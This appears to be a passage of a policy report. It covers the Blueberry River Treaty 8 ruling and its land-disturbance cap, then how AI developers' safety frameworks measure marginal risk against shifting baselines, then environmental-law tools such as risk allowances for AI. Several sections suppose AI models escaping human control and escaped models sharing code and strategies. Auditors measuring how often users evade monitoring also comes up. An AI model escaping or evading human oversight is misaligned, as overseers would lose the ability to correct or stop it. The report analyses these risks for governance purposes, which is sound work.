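### The remedy

On 29 June 2021, Burke declared that the province had breached Treaty 8 and unjustifiably infringed Blueberry's rights, and that it could not continue to authorise activities that did either. Blueberry had asked for a permanent injunction, but Burke preferred declarations because they let a government work out how to comply. She suspended the ban on authorising such activities for six months and ordered both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects.

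The ruling did not affect existing approvals, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*. A company with a permit could therefore still build, even though its project would add to a total amount of development that the court had found too high. The ruling did restrict new approvals. Its declarations prevented further resource activity without justification across 3.8 million hectares, about 4% of the province, according to the BC Energy Regulator's slides for industry, *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop*.

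The province did not appeal. It negotiated an interim agreement with Blueberry in 2021 and a fuller one in January 2023.

### A cap on new disturbance

The 2023 agreement limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year in the claim area and rules out new disturbance in some places, according to the news report *B.C. government, Blueberry River First Nations reach land management agreement*. It also provides C$87.5 million to Blueberry over three years and a C$200 million fund, due to be in place by 2025, to restore damaged land.

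TDS's *Blueberry River First Nation and British Columbia Sign Implementation Agreement* explains that the limits on development are meant to apply until a system for managing cumulative effects is in place. The agreement also protects old forest and traplines and sets aside 650,000 hectares, equal to about a sixth of the territory. Companies can deduct some of their restoration spending from the royalties they owe, according to Fasken's *BC agreement with Blueberry River and other Nations reopen land to development* (2023).

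The 750 hectares of new disturbance allowed each year would directly cover about 0.02% of the claim area. But companies could use the whole allowance to build 750 kilometres of roads 10 metres wide. With the 250-metre buffer from the trial, those roads could affect more than 380 square kilometres, or 1% of the claim area, if all of them crossed undisturbed land. A limit on area alone would therefore leave much of the harm uncontrolled. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) provides for caps on linear disturbance as well as on area.

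The regulation also made the limits part of the province's oil and gas law, in response to Burke's finding that earlier protections were unenforceable. It includes a direction on how to allocate the cap, because companies now have to share it.

The cap limits how much disturbance companies add each year, so it works more like an increment under US air law than a pollution budget. But an increment applies where the air is still clean, and the court had found that Blueberry's territory was already too disturbed. Total disturbance will fall only if the land recovers faster than companies clear it. Funding can cover removing roads and replanting seismic lines, but a newly planted site will take many decades to grow into the old forest that moose need in winter.

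Blueberry may also receive a share of oil and gas revenue. Its members would then get some benefit from development they have long had to live beside, but a stricter limit could cost the community money. Chief Desjarlais said the aim was to build relationships rather than stop business. Two conservation groups praised the agreement in a British Columbia government release.

### Companies and neighbouring First Nations

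Gas and forestry companies have reason to object to how the limit was imposed. They had followed the rules and obtained their permits, and for decades nobody had told them how much development the treaty allowed. Like the eleventh firm at the lake, whichever company needed the next approval bore part of the burden of the ruling, even if earlier companies had done more damage. A limit set in the 1990s would have given companies more warning and more choice about where to build.

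The ruling also left other First Nations with a stake in an agreement between Blueberry and the province. According to the slides for industry, the Treaty 8 First Nations share the territory and its hunting, fishing and trapping rights. A cap on one community's claim area could push drilling onto land that its neighbours use, and could also restrict projects in the claim area that those neighbours support.

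The province had been negotiating with the other seven Treaty 8 Nations in British Columbia since 2021. Two days after announcing the Blueberry agreement, it announced agreements with four of them. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC's changing regulatory landscape* describes a shared approach to planning land and resources. Shared planning covers an area better suited to managing caribou, which cross the boundaries of legal claims, but it requires many more parties to agree on any limit.

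### How much depended on the treaty

Blueberry won because it held a constitutional right that development had eroded. A town that had lost the same forest and moose, but had no treaty, could not have brought this claim. It might have challenged an inadequate environmental assessment, but a court would usually have sent the assessment back for more work without deciding whether total development was too high.

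The treaty also supplied a baseline that did not move with each new permit. Burke compared Blueberry's situation with what the Crown had promised in 1899 and 1900, not with the already damaged landscape of 2015. This baseline allowed for some change, which the signatories had expected, but it meant that past damage counted in Blueberry's favour. Some Canadian assessors have instead cited past damage as a reason to call further harm insignificant.

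According to *B.C. Supreme Court Declares Breach of Treaty 8*, by the law firm Blakes, other First Nations hold similar treaty rights, and similar claims were under way across Canada when Burke ruled. In *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement*, the law firm MLT Aikins presents the 2023 agreement as a way to settle such claims without a trial. That would spare communities a case like Blueberry's, which took more than six years from filing to judgment.

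Burke's decision does not bind courts elsewhere in Canada. British Columbia did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed her test in that case. Another government could therefore still contest a similar claim by arguing for a stricter test based on the Supreme Court of Canada's phrase "no meaningful right."

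## How do AI developers use marginal risk criteria?

The treaty in *Yahey* gave the judge a fixed baseline for measuring the damage to Blueberry's territory, but AI developers mostly choose their own. Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they apply when they find them. Many of them consider a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to a baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide the result.

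### What developers compare a model with

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help amateurs plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. With the model, 36% of the volunteers produce a workable plan. The table gives invented results for volunteers who used other tools.

| Baseline | Volunteers who succeed | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search, no AI | 10% | 26 points |
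| Best AI models of 2023 | 12% | 24 points |
| The company's previous model | 30% | 6 points |
| Best competing model | 34% | 2 points |

If the company required stricter safeguards for any increase above 10 points, the new model would need them when compared with internet search or the AI of 2023, but not when compared with its predecessor or a rival, even though all four calculations are correct.

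Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give real examples of several baselines in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. The brief cites a 2024 assessment by a UK government institute that compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version. Some researchers also compare a model with human performance on the same task.

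A company may use different baselines at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic first judged a model without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could take competitors into account when it decided which safeguards to require. The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

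*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by including only the technology of 2023. The label is loose, since capable chatbots already existed in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, the new model adds 24 points to the 2023 baseline but only 2 to the post-AI baseline.

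Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. A reader who learns that a model "adds little risk" may therefore not know whether it is slightly more dangerous than a search engine or than the most dangerous model on the market. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

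### Comparisons with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Some of these references were minor. Amazon asked whether a model gave "material 'uplift'" beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Those tools might include other companies' models. Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in its comparison.

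In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". But it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to reduce that risk.

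OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Before then, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new section, it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, its names for the two most serious levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It then had to meet four conditions:

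- assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- share information to support that claim

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to judge that the drop did not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, which is a stricter condition if OpenAI takes it seriously. But Williams and colleagues note that companies' frameworks do not explain how the companies would assess this.

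Meta's 2025 framework included marginal risk in its definition of critical risk. It treated a model as a critical risk only if a particular catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival release equally dangerous models in the same week, and terrorists could use either one for the same attack. Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

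Williams and colleagues give a similar example from liability law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the other owners also failed to provide protection. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face comparable claims, though they do not offer a full legal analysis.

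Reviewers disagree about when Google DeepMind began to make such comparisons. Williams and colleagues trace them to its February 2025 framework, where the company wrote that its precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the September version was the first to let the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it increased risk only slightly relative to competitors.

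The company also changed its reasons for relaxing security. In February, it could do so if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The corresponding example in September referred only to publicly available models with weaker security.

### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the overall danger depends on many developers. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

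Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. This description omits the earlier clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a competitor was less careful.

Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry, which is more demanding. For example, if a model could help experts develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to cover more uses of the model with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommends that the industry do more, probably including security that even well-funded attackers would struggle to defeat, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

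GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development but did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safeguards that were more effective and would cost about the same. Since February, the policy has included an appendix of competitor-related commitments, which aim to keep Anthropic in line with its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. So a competitor's conduct can now raise Anthropic's standards, but only if Anthropic can find out what the competitor is doing.

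One part of the policy still uses a fixed baseline. To decide whether a model could help a team create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace a leading specialist whom the team would "otherwise" need to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. On that reading, better models released since 2023 do not make a new model look safer.

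OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework and added to it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. If a company releases a model at that level, competitors that use a post-AI baseline can count the model's available abilities as part of the existing risk.

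In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework that contained its 2025 definition of a critical risk. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduces the replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". Later that month, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks from its new model, Muse Spark, "to acceptable levels". That phrase alone does not show whether Meta measured the risk from zero or from what other models already made possible.

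### Why developers use marginal risk

AI developers cannot easily estimate absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can draw on long records of how often components fail, but nobody has comparable records of pandemics started with an AI model's help or of AI systems escaping human control.

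A company can give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only a search engine, then compare their results. This provides evidence about the model's own contribution, but it does not reveal the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and what else might stop them.

A marginal test can also direct effort to where it changes the outcome. In their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an early and influential case for judging an open model by the risk it adds beyond that from closed models and non-AI sources. If a library book already contains clear instructions for an attack, withholding an open model that repeats them deprives researchers of a useful tool and may not prevent the attack. A model that helps attackers do something new would still fail the test.

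Developers apply similar reasoning to safeguards, which cost money, take time to build and may block legitimate uses. If attackers can easily switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, one company's strict safeguards may achieve little. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceeded with weaker protections. It would also not reflect changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

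Other industries use relative standards too. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, while older AI models usually remain in use after a new one is released. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

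### How small increases accumulate

The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. In the volunteer example, suppose developers may release any model that raises the success rate less than 5 points above that of the best available model. If each release adds 4 points, the rate rises from 34% to 74% after ten releases. Every developer passes the test, but the final rate is 62 points higher than with the best models of 2023.

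Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. Each company may reasonably judge its own contribution small, but the total may rise unnoticed unless a regulator or another body monitors it. Ziosi and colleagues add that when companies use different baselines, they may make the problem worse and create a false sense of safety. They list as an open problem how to assess AI risk so that companies can be compared and accumulated risk can still be detected.

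None of these works measures how much AI risk has accumulated. Williams and colleagues call the scenario plausible, and their brief has not gone through formal peer review. Their argument rests on simple arithmetic and on what the companies' frameworks allow. The same arithmetic applies to the lake, and agencies have made the same mistake in real environmental reviews, as the FAA did when reviewing aircraft noise over Zion National Park.

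Supporters of marginal tests could reply that total risk may also fall, since better defences against cyberattacks or faster vaccine development would reduce the harm a given model could do. This possibility is a reason to estimate total risk regularly, because comparing a model only with the previous one would leave out both these improvements and the accumulated risk.

### When the least careful developer sets the baseline

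Risk can accumulate slowly, but a baseline based on competitors' models can also shift suddenly. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, every company that compares itself with that model has a reason to relax its own. Williams and colleagues warn that a single "defector" could start a race to the bottom this way. Requiring companies to remain more protective than the worst competitor slows the decline, but the required minimum still falls if that competitor weakens its safeguards again.

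A company might also misjudge a competitor's model. To lower its own safeguards without adding much risk, the company needs to know that the competitor's model is as capable as it appears, that its protections are weaker, and that attackers would use it. Companies find even their own models hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Companies know less about a competitor's model, because the competitor may keep some safeguards secret or exaggerate the model's abilities.

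The assumption about attackers may fail too. A terrorist may not know which model is most dangerous, or may lack the skill and computing power to run an open one. If a famous company relaxes the safeguards on its easy-to-use chatbot, the terrorist may succeed with it even though a more dangerous model was already available. Williams and colleagues also point to harms that depend on the number of users, such as bad medical advice, which can spread when a second company copies the first one's weak safeguards.

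Competition and bias make these errors more likely to result in weaker safeguards. A company that wants to release a product quickly has an incentive to believe that its own protections are strong and its competitor's are weak. Some cooperation between companies could reduce the uncertainty, and OpenAI and Anthropic collaborated on evaluations in 2025. But a careless developer may not want competitors to inspect its safeguards.

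### What the EU and California allow

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. It distinguishes security measures, such as protecting a model from theft, from safety measures, such as making it refuse dangerous requests. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let developers compare security risks with those from open models. The logic is fairly clear, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

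They found it less clear whether developers may use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so unfamiliarity with the text is unlikely to explain their uncertainty.

The Code also requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for errors in testing, safeguards that fail, and improvements in a model's abilities after its assessment. They found that companies' thresholds often lacked such margins. A margin makes a company's own estimate more cautious, but if each company measures only the risk its own model adds, the total risk can still rise unnoticed.

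Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework allows a company to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, the company could argue that doing so complies with the framework.

### No framework caps the total

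None of the frameworks in these reviews appears to limit the total risk from all developers, and most do not set a clear limit even for one company. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. The reviewers assessed only what companies had published, so a company may have a clearer limit internally.

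Ziosi and colleagues found a similar gap within individual companies. The companies' frameworks usually deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers separately, and rarely explain how to decide whether a model's combined risk is acceptable. Unlike phosphorus in a river, which can be added up in pounds, these harms have no common unit.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing the total risk. It acknowledges in its policy that the risk from the whole industry is what matters to society, and its recommendations aim to keep that risk low. But it recommends that each developer argue that its own models would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, so several developers could each make a convincing case while the combined risk kept rising. Anthropic thinks third parties, probably including national regulators, should decide which developers have to make these arguments and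 whether the arguments are good enough. It says of its own recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

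## Which environmental rules could carry over to AI risk, and where does the comparison fail?

Writers on AI policy have borrowed from environmental law for years, but mostly its procedures. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) drew three mechanisms from it: public oversight, including mandatory impact assessments open to public comment; independent monitoring of AI's effects on society; and rights to information, participation and access to courts, even for people who cannot show that AI has harmed them individually. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) takes a related lesson from environmental impact assessment, that who has to answer to whom matters more than what the report contains. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses the environmental impact statement as a model for documenting AI, but notes that NEPA's incremental procedure made a holistic approach difficult.

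Such procedures could help outsiders learn about a model, but as under NEPA, disclosure alone would not limit the total risk. Applying the rules that do limit totals to AI is more speculative. Where no author is named, the AI examples that follow are therefore extrapolations from environmental law with invented numbers.

### A baseline fixed at a date

To fix a baseline, a regulator would choose a date and record how well people could perform dangerous tasks with the tools available then. This is easier for AI than for air in one respect, because a laboratory can store an old model and test it again, while nobody can go back and measure the air of 1975. A repeat test would still be imperfect, because search engines and volunteers' skills would have changed since the first one.

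*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common danger thresholds that outsiders could check at every company. A company would cross the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. The paper measures progress with an index that combines scores on many tests.

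They applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. It scored 16 points higher than a model the company had released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. Two older models gave a baseline rate of about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as the baseline and did not cross the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues want to calculate the trend over a fixed period, because a trend continually updated with recent progress might never be broken. With the baseline of 16 points a year, a company crosses the threshold at about 82. If regulators reset the baseline to Mythos Preview's pace, the next model would have to reach 218 points a year to cross it.

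### A written ceiling on added harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for setting limits before anyone estimates a model's risk, because once companies have an estimate, they have strong incentives to call it acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives them a reason to produce lower estimates, so regulators may need to make their own estimates. Air quality increments can create the same incentive, since applicants usually supply the pollution modeling used to decide whether they pass.

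For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm as follows:

Expected harm per year = attempted attacks per year × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

The harm AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm is $60 million a year, so AI has added $40 million.

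The paper applies this to all cybercrime, which it assumes costs $500 billion a year without AI. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. The paper compares this with the $1 billion in damage that California and New York laws use as part of their definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a company would have to limit dangerous users' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

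These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves. The $500 billion could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the added harm would still be about $14 billion. The comparison with the laws is also loose, since California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the estimate is an annual total, mostly from small crimes.

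Their proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stricter safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both would have met the trigger in the same month, although only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold at the time.

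Regulators could not set a similar trigger for biological weapons. Researchers can check cybercrime forecasts against breach reports and other records, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check forecasts against. No existing test of biological ability covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has enough independent validation. A regulator could therefore write down a ceiling on biological risk but could not yet tell how close the world was to it.

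Even the cyber limit applies to one model at a time. Ten models that each added $0.9 billion would all be below the $1 billion limit but could together add $9 billion. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes an enforceable limit on how independently each system can act and likens it to an emission standard, which also limits each source but not the total.

### Exemptions, offsets and enforceable safeguards

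An exemption for small contributions would save regulators from examining every minor update. Suppose they exempt any model that raises volunteers' success rate at a dangerous task by less than 1 percentage point. A company could then divide a 10-point advance into eleven releases and avoid review, as developers have done with construction projects under NEPA. To prevent this, regulators could add up the exempt increases from all companies since a fixed date and suspend the exemption when the total reached 3 points.

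Any exemption also assumes that small additions do little harm. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a long dispute over the same assumption in radiation safety. Since the 1950s, US rules have assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Industry has favoured models that treat doses below a threshold as safe, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider its approach. The essay concludes that whoever controls such default assumptions controls the results. Nobody knows which assumption is right for AI. The essay points out that minor changes to a model can meaningfully alter its safety, so the size of an update is a poor measure of its danger.

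Offsets have a counterpart in ordinary risk management. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. An AI company, for example, might release a model that helps hackers and pay to repair enough vulnerable software to compensate. As with air pollution, the regulator would have to check that the repairs were measurable, would last and would not have happened anyway. The company would also have to reduce the same kind of risk that it created, since repairing software does not protect people from biological weapons.

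Anterola and colleagues show how much such an offset might have to achieve. Most of their $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. If AI defences prevented 75% of the added harm from these crimes, about $31 billion of the total would remain. If they prevented all of it, more sophisticated attacks would still add about $18 billion.

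Offsets also have to come in time. If thousands of people have already downloaded an old model, the company does not reduce risk by deleting it from its own servers. Offsets also need a limit on total risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) notes that in pollution credit schemes without a cap, total emissions can keep rising as the economy grows.

Enforceable mitigation may be the easiest idea to borrow from environmental law. If a company says that a model is safe because its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, that figure could become a condition of release, checked by regular tests afterwards. A company that hosts its own model can often repair a safeguard or suspend access within hours, much faster than a factory can rebuild a filter. Anterola and colleagues list what auditors would need to measure, including how often identity checks let the wrong people in, how often users evade monitoring,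 and how well the company protects the model from theft. Some of this data may not be public. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no existing body could compel the audits and impose consequences on companies that miss a common threshold.

### Dividing an allowance among developers

Several papers have proposed risk budgets for AI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a developer divides a fixed amount of risk among different abilities, so a company that wants a better coding model might allot more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the budget for one AI system among its data, hardware and models, and updates its estimates of how much each has used. Competing companies do not share either budget.

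*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes allowances for computation that companies could trade, with the aim of making AI more efficient and reducing its emissions. Computation is much easier to count than risk, but it is a poor substitute for risk because an efficient small model may be more dangerous than a wasteful large one.

A shared risk allowance would look more like a TMDL. Suppose 12% of volunteers could plan a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2023. Regulators fix that baseline and allow a total rise of 20 percentage points, so the ceiling is 32%. For simplicity, assume the increases can be added together.

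| Holder | Points allowed | Points used |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 5 | 4 |
| Developer B | 5 | 5 |
| Developer C | 3 | 4 |
| New developers | 3 | 3 |
| Margin for error | 4 | – |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

Developer A's model would add 8 points without safeguards, so A adds enough safeguards to cut the increase to 4. Developer C needs 4 points but has only 3, so it buys A's spare point. The success rate is now 28%, and every developer has complied. Then a company outside the scheme publishes a model that adds 6 points, which raises the rate to 34%, above the ceiling. Similarly, a river can stay polluted when the sewage plant meets its limit but the farms do not.

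Regulators could check the total risk from AI models by giving volunteers access to every available model at once, much as an air monitor measures pollution from all sources together. But regulators would still need to know how much each developer had contributed, and that depends on how the risks combine.

### Ten models with a 1% risk each

Ten factories that each discharge 1 pound of phosphorus into a river add 10 pounds in total. But if each of ten AI models, considered alone, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, their combined risk could be very different from 10%.

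If ten models each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The risks might be independent if each model could escape human control for reasons unrelated to the others.

If the models are perfect substitutes for someone planning an attack, the total stays at 1%, because the attacker needs only one of them. The total could also stay near 1% if all ten developers used the same training method and the only danger was a 1% chance that the method had a hidden flaw. But then all ten models might fail together, and the disaster could be much worse.

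Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. One might be good at finding weaknesses in software and another at exploiting them. Ten models form 45 pairs. If each pair creates a further independent risk of 0.5%, the total risk is about 28%.

| How the risks combine | Total risk | Added by the tenth model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | 0 points |
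| Each pair adds a further 0.5% risk | 27.8% | 4.1 points |

A regulator who added the ten separate risks would get 10% in every case, which is nearly right in the first, ten times too high in the second and much too low in the third. Pollutants can also interact, as some pesticides do, but a regulator can usually start from a measured concentration. There is no comparable measurement for the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

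Adding different kinds of risk together is harder still. Ziosi and colleagues mention weighted sums as one method, but it is unclear how heavily discrimination should count relative to a cyberattack, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### When does one more unsafe model add no risk?

Companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones are assuming something close to the second case. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that have to hold for this to add no misuse risk, if the two models are equally capable:

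- people who want to do harm know about the competitor's unsafe model
- they can switch to it easily
- they gain nothing from using both models together

They consider the first two questionable, since an attacker may know only the more famous company's model or find it easier to use. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because two models may have different strengths.

The conditions cover only deliberate misuse, not harms such as bad medical advice that grow with the number of users. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues think it even less likely that the total risk would stay the same. If one model carries a 1% risk of disaster, adding a second with the same risk could nearly double the chance, and models that escaped might exchange code and strategies.

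The assumption is most plausible for a narrow misuse that a free, well-known model already makes easy. A company relying on the assumption could reasonably be required to show that all three conditions hold for each kind of harm.

### Disasters with more than one sufficient cause

Another objection to marginal tests is that only about three to ten companies build the most capable models. If they contributed equally and their risks added up, each would account for between a tenth and a third of the total. If that total included an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of that chance would probably be unacceptable too.

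This arithmetic fails when the risk is very high, because one company may make a disaster likely on its own. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three. The third developer therefore raises the chance of disaster by only about 2.9 points, from 86.4% to 89.3%.

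| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer can correctly claim to add only 2.9 percentage points of risk. But each of the three can make this claim, because each is the third if the other two are already at work. The claimed additions total less than 9 points, so a regulator who accepted all three claims would account for less than a tenth of the actual risk, which is about 89%.

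The example supports the objection's conclusion but contradicts its arithmetic. A developer that stops alone achieves little, so its staff may reasonably prefer to stay and try to make their own system safer. If all three stop, the risk from them disappears. A joint limit can therefore achieve far more than the sum of what each developer could achieve by stopping alone. The example leaves out the possibility that a third competitor makes the other two hurry, which would increase that competitor's real contribution to the risk.

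### Harms without a single event

Numerical limits may not work for some AI harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that builds up through many uses and decisions, with no single event that reveals it. For example, if officials repeatedly follow similar AI recommendations, they may reinforce the same bias across thousands of cases. Such harm resembles the slow loss of an animal's habitat more than a breach of an air standard, and regulators would need records of many decisions over time to detect it.

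*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) challenges risk-based regulation as a whole, including the kind environmental agencies use. This approach assumes that people can list the harms in advance, that causes stay stable enough to support predictions, and that the rules do not fundamentally change how the system behaves. The paper argues that these assumptions do not hold for AI, because people and companies adapt to it and to the rules. This is a good reason to distrust a precise risk budget. But fisheries and forests are complex too, and their complexity has usually been an argument for closer monitoring and a wider margin, not for abandoning limits.

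### Recall, permits and borders

A regulator who finds too much phosphorus in a river can order a factory to discharge less, and the river may recover. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. They can copy it, train it further and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow for the possibility that an openly released model will cause more harm than the same model behind a public service. Under a shared allowance, an open release would use up its points permanently, unless better defences later made the model less dangerous. An AI regulator would so have to decide before release, when it knew least about how people would use the model.

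The forever chemicals in the essay's title are a closer comparison for AI than smog. These long-lasting industrial chemicals (PFAS) spread into clothing, food packaging and drinking water before the public knew of the danger. Toxicologists at their manufacturer DuPont had seen signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence. The essay acknowledges that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while new AI models keep appearing, and that limits on systems that produce text and images raise questions of free expression that limits on chemicals do not.

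Most of the environmental rules also depend on an authority that can refuse permission. A large plant in an area with clean air needs a permit before construction starts, and in US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For a shared AI allowance, some authority would have to set a total limit, divide it and refuse any release that exceeded it. Without such an authority, companies could still publish their baselines and test results, but a developer that ignored the limit would face no penalty.

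That authority would also need international reach. The Chesapeake Bay's pollution budget covers only one watershed, but a model published in one country can help an attacker in any other. A national allowance could limit the risk that domestic developers add, but it could not keep total risk below a ceiling if foreign developers released equally dangerous models. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* points to proposals for treaties that would cap the computing power used to train advanced models worldwide. Such a cap would be easier to verify than a limit on risk, but governments would still have to agree on who could use how much computing power.
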